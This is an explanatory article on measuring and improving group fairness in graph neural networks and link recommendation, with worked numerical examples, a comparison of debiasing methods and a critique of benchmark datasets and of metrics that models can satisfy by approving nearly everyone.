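They propose a measure from research on search engines and recommendations, normalised discounted KL-divergence (NDKL). It compares the mix of pair types among the first k suggestions, π̂ₖ, with the mix among the links in the existing network, π:

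NDKL = (1/Z) Σ D(π̂ₖ, π) / log₂(k + 1)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π̂ₖ ln(π̂ₖ/π) over the pair types, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. The outer sum runs over all positions k in the list, and dividing by log₂(k + 1) gives earlier positions more weight. Z is the sum of the weights 1/log₂(k + 1).

Suppose 50% of existing links are man–man, 30% woman–woman and 20% mixed, and a list of ten suggestions has the same proportions. If the five man–man pairs come first, then the woman–woman pairs and then the mixed ones, the NDKL is 0.51. If the types alternate as evenly as possible, it is about 0.20. The NDKL can't reach zero, because the first suggestion has to be of a single type.

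Oldenburg and colleagues tried to reproduce these findings and found that the original code did not match the paper. For instance, it calculated the target mix from the number of people in each group instead of the number of links. The criticism of the statistical parity gap still held after they corrected the code. The gap hardly changed when one type of same-group pair displaced the other in the rankings, while NDKL changed a lot. A second ranking measure, which adds up each type's exposure over the whole list before making a single comparison, agreed with NDKL.

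However, Oldenburg and colleagues warn that a low score on the proposed replacement, NDKL, shows only that the suggestions match the existing network and that they may reproduce any historical bias in it. In the Oklahoma network, 63% of friendships were between people of the same gender, so a system would get the best NDKL if 63% of its suggestions were same-gender, whereas dyadic parity would require about 50%. The choice of measure should therefore depend on whether the goal is to reduce segregation or only to avoid making it worse.

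An NDKL score of zero means that each type of pair gets suggestions in proportion to its number of true links. This is Thorndike's 1971 condition, applied to pairs and checked at every position in the list. Like his condition, NDKL does not measure whether the suggestions are correct. A system could reach the right proportions with random pairs, so Mattos and colleagues also report the share of correct predictions.

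### Dependence, degree and position

Statistical tests for a gap between groups usually treat people as independent. Zhang et al. (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, observe that fairness research commonly makes the same assumption, although graph data are dependent by nature. A graph neural network adds to this dependence because it averages over each person's neighbours, and friends share many of them.

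Suppose a model selects 50% of 1,000 people in group A and 45% of 1,000 in group B. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points, and a 5-point gap would probably not be due to chance. But if people belong to circles of 20 friends from the same group, and decisions within a circle have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large. The standard error is then 4.9 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. This problem is worse in link prediction. The Oklahoma network has 4.8 million pairs but only 3,111 people, and one very popular person affects thousands of pairs.

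The "±" figures in graph papers rarely show how much the gap between groups might differ among other people. Mattos et al. and Oldenburg et al., for example, repeated each experiment three times with different random seeds, so their figures show how much the result depends on chance in splitting the data and training the model.

A model can also work better for people with many connections than for people with few. In a variation on the averaging example, the two groups are repayers and defaulters, and each neighbour has an 80% chance of sharing a person's outcome. A model that approves people whose neighbours average more than 0.5 approves about 81% of repayers with ten neighbours but only 61% of those with one. Researchers call this degree bias, and *Marginal Nodes Matter* (2023) cites several attempts to reduce it.

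Equality of opportunity detects degree bias only if the groups differ in how well connected they are. Suppose 80% of the people who repay in group A have ten neighbours and the rest have one, while in group B only 30% have ten. The true positive rates are then 77% and 67%. An auditor can see from the 10-point gap that something is wrong, but would have to compare people with the same number of neighbours to find out what. If both groups have the same mix, the gap is zero, but the isolated people in both are still at a disadvantage. Recent immigrants, for example, might be isolated in this way, and an audit by sex would miss their disadvantage.

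Distance from the labelled nodes can matter in a similar way. A bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, and a model trained on their records may be less accurate in parts of the network where few people have borrowed. In 2021, Jiaqi Ma and co-authors linked a graph neural network's accuracy for a group of nodes to that group's distance from the labelled nodes. An auditor is also likely to have few true outcomes in parts of the network with few past borrowers, so the equal opportunity gap is hardest to measure where the model may be least accurate.

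Finally, a favourable decision can also benefit the recipient's neighbours in the graph, but the formulas count only the recipient. Suppose a city tells 100 people in each of two equally large groups about a free training scheme, so the selection rates are equal. The people selected have 20 friends each in group A and two each in group B, and in both groups 80% of these friends are from the same group. If everyone selected passes the news on and no friends overlap, it reaches another 1,600 people in group A through members of their own group, but only 160 in group B.

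## Training graph models to meet the criteria

A graph model's averaging step helps it predict outcomes, but often also reveals people's groups. Developers who want only the better predictions can change the links, penalise gaps between groups during training, hide the group from the model, correct the averaging step or adjust the finished predictions.

### The usual data sets

Most papers on these methods use the same few networks. *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2025) uses five of them.

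| Data set | Nodes | What a link means | Sensitive attribute | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | 66,569 users of a Slovak social network | Friendship | Region | Field of work |
| NBA | About 400 basketball players | Connection on Twitter | Nationality | Salary above the median |
| German | 1,000 bank clients | Similar account details | Gender | Credit risk |
| Credit | 30,000 credit card holders | Similar payment records | Age | Default |
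| Bail | 18,876 defendants | Similar demographics and criminal records | Race | Whether a court grants bail |

Only Pokec-n, the related sample Pokec-z and NBA record connections that people made themselves. German, Credit and Bail began as tables, and researchers turned them into graphs by linking similar records. These links add no information, because anyone with the features can compute them.

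*Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024) tested whether models benefit from the links in these three data sets. An ordinary neural network that did not use them was about as accurate as the graph models, and its gaps were no larger. The paper concludes that the data sets may be unsuitable for research on fair graph learning. The way researchers drew the links may also have created some of the homophily that the methods are meant to counteract. Bail's links depend partly on demographic similarity, so defendants of the same race could be linked more often. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use all three data sets.

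### Changing the links

In the earlier averaging example, with eight of ten neighbours from a person's own group, the best guess at that group was right 83% of the time. A developer can reduce the share of same-group neighbours to two-thirds by adding two links to the other group or removing four links within the group. The best guess is right 72% of the time after adding links and 66% after removing them. But removing links also makes repayers harder to recognise, because it leaves six neighbours to average over instead of twelve.

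FairDrop removes same-group links at random during training. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead targets same-group links that involve a well-connected person or belong to a triangle of mutual friends, because repeated averaging spreads information widely through such links. The method leaves out a random 10% to 30% of these links in each averaging step and gives the rest less weight. It also penalises the statistical parity gap.

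The paper's own tests suggest that carefully choosing which links to filter adds little. Filtering the same number of links at random gave a smaller statistical parity gap on four of the five data sets. One likely reason is that the method treats roughly the better-connected half of all people as well connected, so most same-group links qualify for filtering. The penalty mattered more, since removing it raised the gap on a graph made from US census data from 3.4 to 21.8 points.

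Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, add links instead, which a social network could suggest to its users. Their method, FairGuide, does not need to know what a later model will predict. It works on communities, because community membership tends to be correlated with many outcomes:

1. Sort users into communities by their features, then adjust each user's membership to reflect their neighbours' memberships.
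2. Measure how differently the two groups are spread over the communities.
3. Estimate how much each missing link would reduce this difference, with a bonus for links between groups.
4. Add 100 of the most promising links, with some randomness in the choice, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Adding 3% more links to Pokec-n, about 22,000 or less than one per user, reduced the statistical parity gap of a graph model trained on the network from 8.5 points to 1.3. Adding the same number of links at random gave a gap of 9.2 points. The network stayed divided, though. When a standard algorithm sorted users into communities, the two regions' distributions differed by 83 points before the change and 74 points after it. The experiment assumes that users accept every suggested link.

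Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, change which neighbours the model averages over. In Pokec-n, 46,134 of the 66,569 users had no friend from the other region. For each friend from the same region, the method looks for a user with similar features from the other region and averages over that user instead. After these replacements, about half of the average user's 16.5 neighbours come from the other region. The model is then averaging over people the user may never have met, so it is no longer clear why the model needs the network.

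### Penalising both gaps

Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues leave the graph alone and add two penalties to the loss that training minimises:

L = L_pred + α L_EO + β L_SP

L_SP = \|p̄(A) − p̄(B)\|

L_EO = \|p̄(A, Y = 1) − p̄(B, Y = 1)\|

L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, and the developer chooses α and β. p̄(A) is the average predicted probability for people in group A, and p̄(A, Y = 1) is the average for people in group A whose outcome is positive. Both averages include only people whose outcome and group the developer knows.

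Suppose the predicted probability of repayment averages 0.55 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Among people who actually repay, the averages are 0.70 and 0.60. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.20. The formula uses only the model's probabilities, so a developer can add the penalty to any graph model, including one that already uses another fairness method.

They added it to seven models on each of the five data sets. The statistical parity gap fell in 31 of the 35 cases and the equal opportunity gap in 28. Accuracy changed little in most cases.

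Here too, the groups' average scores can match while the decisions differ. A model can also reduce both penalties to zero by giving everyone the same score. When base rates differ, it can do so by giving higher scores to people in the disadvantaged group who will default.

### Hiding the attribute

In 2021, Enyan Dai and Suhang Wang published FairGNN, a method that many later papers use for comparison. It trains a graph model against an adversary, a second model trained to predict each person's group from the graph model's representation of that person.

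Dai and Wang designed FairGNN for networks where many people's groups are unknown. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues mention, for example, that only 14% of teenage Facebook users make their full profiles public. FairGNN trains another graph model, the estimator, on the people whose group is known and uses it to guess everyone else's. Homophily makes this easier because friends are usually from the same group. In Pokec-n, where the groups are regions, the average user has 16.5 neighbours, fewer than one of them from the other region. But the estimator is likely to be wrong most often about people with many friends in the other group.

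FairGNN's adversary is designed to promote statistical parity. EqGNN, published by Uriel Singer and Kira Radinsky in 2021, targets equalized odds by adding a sampler that learns how common each group is among people with the same true outcome. For the lender with 2,000 applicants, 71% of repayers and 38% of defaulters belong to group A, so the sampler assigns a repayer to group A with probability 0.71 and a defaulter with probability 0.38. A discriminator then receives each person's prediction and true outcome, along with either their real group or the sampled one, and predicts whether the group is real. If no discriminator can do better than chance, the predictions satisfy equalized odds.

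### Correcting the averaging step

Kariotakis and Konar build the correction into their model, FairProp. An ordinary neural network first produces a description of each node from its features. The model then averages these descriptions over neighbours several times, mixing in some of the original description each time. After every step, it shifts each description:

new h(v) = h(v) + average over everyone − average over v's group

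In the averaging example, the group averages after one step were 0.8 for group A and 0.2 for group B. With equally large groups, the overall average is 0.5, so subtracting 0.3 from every value in group A and adding 0.3 to every value in group B makes the two averages equal. Shifting each group to the overall average in this way works for any network.

A single shift at the end would also equalise them, but shifting after every step allows the network to spread the correction, so that linked people keep similar descriptions. Kariotakis and Konar show that, in a simplified case, the smaller group suffers almost all the loss of accuracy from a single shift at the end.

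FairProp has no penalty for the developer to tune. But the shift depends on a person's group, so the model needs this information for every decision. Two applicants with the same finances and the same friends get different scores if they belong to different groups, which creates the same legal difficulty as setting a separate threshold for each group.

Selection rates also depend on the spread within each group. When Kariotakis and Konar tried to shrink that spread in a link predictor, the gap in selection rates fell to zero only once the model could barely distinguish links from non-links, because the descriptions were converging on a single point.

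### Adjusting the predictions

PostProcess, a 2023 method by Arpit Merchant and Carlos Castillo, changes the predictions of a trained graph model to reduce differences in error rates between groups. It treats the model as a black box, so it works whether or not the model used links.

The number of errors added by meeting a criterion depends on whose predictions change. Suppose a graph model approves 80% of repayers in group A but only 60% in group B. Group B has 200 applicants who would repay and 800 who would default. The model also approves 10% of group B's defaulters, so it refuses 80 repayers and 720 defaulters in that group. Approving a random half of these 800 refused applicants would raise group B's true positive rate to 80%, which meets equality of opportunity. But the extra loans would go to 40 repayers and 360 defaulters, raising the false positive rate from 10% to 55%. If the model's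 scores are available, lowering the threshold for group B usually achieves the same true positive rate with far fewer loans to defaulters.

### Whether the results hold up

The table compares models before and after each method. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive cases the model gets right and the share of negative cases it gets right. The gaps are in percentage points.

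| Method | Data | Measure of accuracy | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New links | Pokec-n | F1 | 66.8 → 66.2 | 8.5 → 1.3 | 11.9 → 3.1 |
| New links | Pokec-z | F1 | 70.6 → 70.2 | 9.1 → 3.1 | 8.2 → 4.6 |
| Replaced neighbours | Pokec-n | Accuracy | 68.6 → 69.1 | 3.8 → 0.7 | 2.9 → 0.8 |
| Both penalties | Pokec-n | Balanced accuracy | 64.7 → 66.3 | 1.9 → 1.5 | 2.4 → 2.2 |
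| Both penalties | Credit | Balanced accuracy | 64.2 → 64.3 | 9.6 → 1.5 | 8.4 → 1.5 |
| Both penalties | NBA | Balanced accuracy | 65.5 → 67.9 | 7.2 → 8.5 | 15.3 → 14.9 |
| FairProp | Pokec-n | Accuracy | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 | – |
| FairProp | Credit | Accuracy | 80.9 → 80.8 | 3.5 → 0.4 | – |

FairProp aims only at statistical parity, and its main results do not include the equal opportunity gap.

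Most of the improvements are large and reduce accuracy only slightly. But the starting points vary too much to rank the methods from the table. Before correction, the statistical parity gap on Pokec-n ranged from 1.9 to 8.5 points across papers. Some of the gaps before correction are smaller than other papers' gaps after correction on Pokec-z.

On Pokec-n, the plain graph model in *FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gave a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the plain model of Lu, Xu and colleagues. Their statistical parity gaps were 1.7 and 8.5 points respectively, so accuracy does not explain the difference. The papers also differ in the number of labelled users, the size of the model and the length of training, any of which might be responsible.

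FairGNN is a good test of whether rankings carry over because many papers include it. The table gives statistical parity gaps for a plain graph model and for FairGNN.

| Paper | Credit, plain | Credit, FairGNN | Pokec-n, plain | Pokec-n, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 14.6 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues | 9.6 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Lu, Tian and colleagues | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
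| Wo and colleagues | – | – | 3.8 | 3.3 |

FairGNN reduced the gap on Credit in two papers and increased it in another. On Pokec-n, it did worse than the plain model in three of four papers. These results don't show whether FairGNN would help on a new network. Merchant and Castillo compared several methods in 2023 and also found that none offered the best trade-off everywhere.

Papers that use the same dataset can even differ in the prediction task. Lu, Tian and colleagues grouped the fields of work in Pokec-n differently from most papers, and they report 91% accuracy where most papers report about 70%. Kariotakis and Konar's plain model is 67% accurate on Bail, which they call Recidivism, while Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues' plain model has a balanced accuracy of 91%.

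Researchers can barely tell a fair model from an unfair one on the smallest data sets. German has about 250 people in its test set. If they were split evenly between the groups and a model's true approval rate were 70% for each, chance alone would produce a measured gap of 4.6 percentage points on average. For the 100 players in NBA's test set, similarly split and with half predicted to earn more than the median, the figure is 8 points. Most of the statistical parity gaps that papers report on these two data sets are about this size, so small differences between methods mean little even when averaged over several random splits.

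Tuning can also change the results. On German, Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues reached a statistical parity gap of zero with α and β both at 0.9, but the equal opportunity gap was 8.2 points. With α at 0.04 and β at 0.5, the equal opportunity gap was almost zero and the statistical parity gap was 3.1 points. For one model on German, the penalties increased the statistical parity gap from 7.0 to 11.6 points. A longer search for settings reduced it to 8.4 points, which was still worse than using no penalty. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues searched for the best α and β but kept the published settings of the methods they compared against, which gives the new method an advantage.

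*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compares seven existing methods more evenly, running them with four kinds of graph model on nine graphs and tuning the settings for every run. It also varies the rule for deciding when to stop training. One rule maximises accuracy, another maximises F1, and a third maximises their sum minus half the sum of the gaps. The choice of rule matters because a nearly useless model can score well on all three.

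### Models that approve nearly everyone

A model that predicts a positive outcome for everyone has a selection rate and a true positive rate of 100% in every group, so both gaps are zero. Ye and colleagues found that some published methods come close to predicting a positive outcome for everyone.

The problem is worst on Credit, where 78% of people have a positive label. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy, the false positive rate and this 78%. FairSIN, FairGP and DAB-GNN are fairness methods from 2024 and 2025, and FairGSE is Ye and colleagues' own method.

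| Model on Credit | Accuracy | False positive rate | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for everyone | 78% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 84.7% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 55% |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 78.4% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Plain graph model | 75.7% | 46.0% | 14.6 | 12.3 | 68% |
| FairGSE | 75.1% | 41.5% | 5.1 | 3.4 | 69% |

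FairSIN has gaps close to zero and higher accuracy than the plain model. But it is nearly useless, because on average it correctly classifies about four of the roughly 1,650 negative cases in the test set.

A lender using FairSIN's predictions would approve nearly every customer. Ye and colleagues say in one place that FairSIN labels nearly all customers as defaulters, but only about 22% of the customers in these data defaulted, so the 78% with a positive label must be the ones who paid.

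FairSIN's scores are still informative, since they rank a random positive case above a random negative one 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the plain model. A stricter threshold would therefore give more useful decisions, but the gaps might return.

When most labels are positive, a penalty on the gaps can push a model toward approving nearly everyone. Each additional negative case it approves lowers its accuracy, but the groups' rates can differ less as both approach 100%. If a model refuses at most 1% of each group, the statistical parity gap can't exceed 1 percentage point. On Pokec-n, where about half the labels are positive, approving everyone would be wrong about half the time, and the false positive rates of the fairness methods stayed between 18% and 33%.

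The drift can also depend on chance. DAB-GNN's false positive rate on Credit had a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, so some runs were probably close to approving everyone while others were not. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) reports a similar problem on German, where its models struggled to reduce bias "without collapsing to the mode", that is, without always predicting the most common label. Other fair designs struggled there too, and the paper suggests that the artificial links may be the cause.

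Ye and colleagues' remedy is to reweight the links. FairGSE learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every existing link and tries to maximise a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy:

H = − Σ_v (d_v/V) log₂(d_v/V_s) − Σ_s (g_s/V) log₂(V_s/V)

Here d_v is the total weight of person v's links, V_s is the sum of these totals in group s, V is the sum over everyone, and g_s is the weight of the links that leave group s. In the left-hand sum, s is v's own group. The left-hand sum is large when people within a group have similar total weights, and the right-hand sum is large when much of the weight crosses between groups.

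Suppose the groups have equal total weight and everyone has eight neighbours from their own group and two from the other. The right-hand sum is then 0.2. If the model reduces the weight of every same-group link to a quarter, each person's links to each group have a total weight of 2, and the sum rises to 0.5. To keep the graph from changing too much, training also rewards the model for giving each person similar descriptions under the old and new weights.

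Ye and colleagues state a theorem that limits the false positive rate of any classifier trained on the resulting descriptions. The theorem can't be true in general, because a classifier can ignore its input and approve everyone. The experiments are better evidence. When Ye and colleagues removed the part that learns the link weights, the false positive rate on Credit rose considerably while the gaps stayed fairly small.

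FairGSE reduced the plain model's gaps on the Credit dataset by about two-thirds or more without raising the false positive rate. The claim that its false positive rate is 39% lower than that of the best earlier methods is less impressive. The figure matches a comparison with one method, FairVGNN, on Pokec-n, where FairGSE's rate was 18.5% and FairVGNN's was 30.4%. FairGP's rate on the same data was 19.0%, though it was less accurate than FairGSE.

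Adding equalized odds to the tests would not have revealed the problem with FairSIN, since a model that approves everyone also satisfies equalized odds. An auditor would have to check the false positive rate itself, the selection rates or balanced accuracy. Including the model that approves everyone as a baseline in every table also helps.

These measures also matter during training. On Ye and colleagues' Credit figures, FairSIN would beat FairGSE under all three of the benchmark's stopping rules. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues instead select models by balanced accuracy minus the average of the two gaps, plus a constant, and FairGSE would be far ahead on that score.

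When a paper omits the false positive rate, a reader can often calculate it from the share of positive labels, F1, and either accuracy or balanced accuracy. This method gives 45% for Ye and colleagues' plain model on Credit, close to the 46% they measured. For Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues' plain model on Credit, it suggests a rate of about 50% without the two penalties and 47% with them. The smaller gaps with the penalties therefore do not seem to come from approving nearly everyone.

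### When nobody knows the sensitive attribute

FairGNN's estimator needs data on some people whose group is known. Sometimes a developer has no such data, often because of privacy law. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) divide the methods for this situation into those that guess people's groups and those that work without them.

fairGNN-WOD, Fairwos and Themis guess the attribute and then train the model to be fair with respect to the guesses. If the guesses are poor, the model may correct for differences between the wrong groups. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Pokec-z, Fairwos increased the equal opportunity gap of one plain graph model from 6.5 to 8.5 points. With another kind of graph model, it increased the statistical parity gap from 3.6 to 6.5.

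Grad2Fair avoids guessing. It relies on the idea that a model learns the patterns of the majority first, so people from a disadvantaged group are more likely to be among its mistakes. It trains in two stages:

1. Train a model mainly on the examples about which it is already most confident, which exaggerates its reliance on majority patterns.
2. Find the people this model misclassifies and train a new model that gives them more weight.

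The extra weight depends on how strongly a small change in a person's features would change the loss. The method rescales this sensitivity, k, to lie between 0 and 1, then gives each misclassified person a weight of 1 + λk. For example, if λ = 10 and k = 0.3, the weight is 4.

On Credit, Grad2Fair reduced the statistical parity gap from 11.9 to 4.7 points and the equal opportunity gap from 9.4 to 3.6, while accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%. But the false positive rate, estimated from accuracy and F1, seems to have risen from about 38% to about 60%, so part of the improvement may come from approving more people of every kind. On Pokec-n, the statistical parity gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points, the equal opportunity gap from 4.1 to 2.2, and accuracy from 68.6% to 67.2%.

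The method also gives more weight to people whom the model misclassifies for other reasons, such as a wrong label. Its development relied partly on the sensitive attribute. Zhu and colleagues report the Credit and Pokec-n results without the first stage, because leaving it out improved them. On Credit, the improvement included fairness, which they could measure only because they knew everyone's group. A developer without this information could not make the choice on that basis.

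They also propose GradDist, a way to detect bias without the attribute. It plots the sensitivities of the misclassified people and looks for two peaks, on the theory that each peak represents a group. The further apart the peaks, the more biased the model is supposed to be. On three families of artificial data, the measure correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the amount of bias the researchers had put in.

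Sensitivities in real networks may not form two peaks. On Pokec-z, the sensitivities of the two groups overlapped completely, yet the plain graph model had a statistical parity gap of 8.2 points. GradDist would probably miss a gap like this. It could also find two peaks unrelated to the sensitive attribute, such as one for people with many friends and one for people with few.

Checking either criterion requires knowing the group of at least some people in the test data. A company could ask a random sample of users to state their group and keep the answers from the developers. To measure a selection rate gap to within about 2 points, it would need roughly 5,000 people from each group if their decisions were independent, and more in a network where friends tend to get the same decision. For the equal opportunity gap, it would need a similar number of people from each group whose true outcome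 is positive, and would also have to find out those outcomes. People who decline to answer may differ from those who agree, so even a large sample can give the wrong gap.
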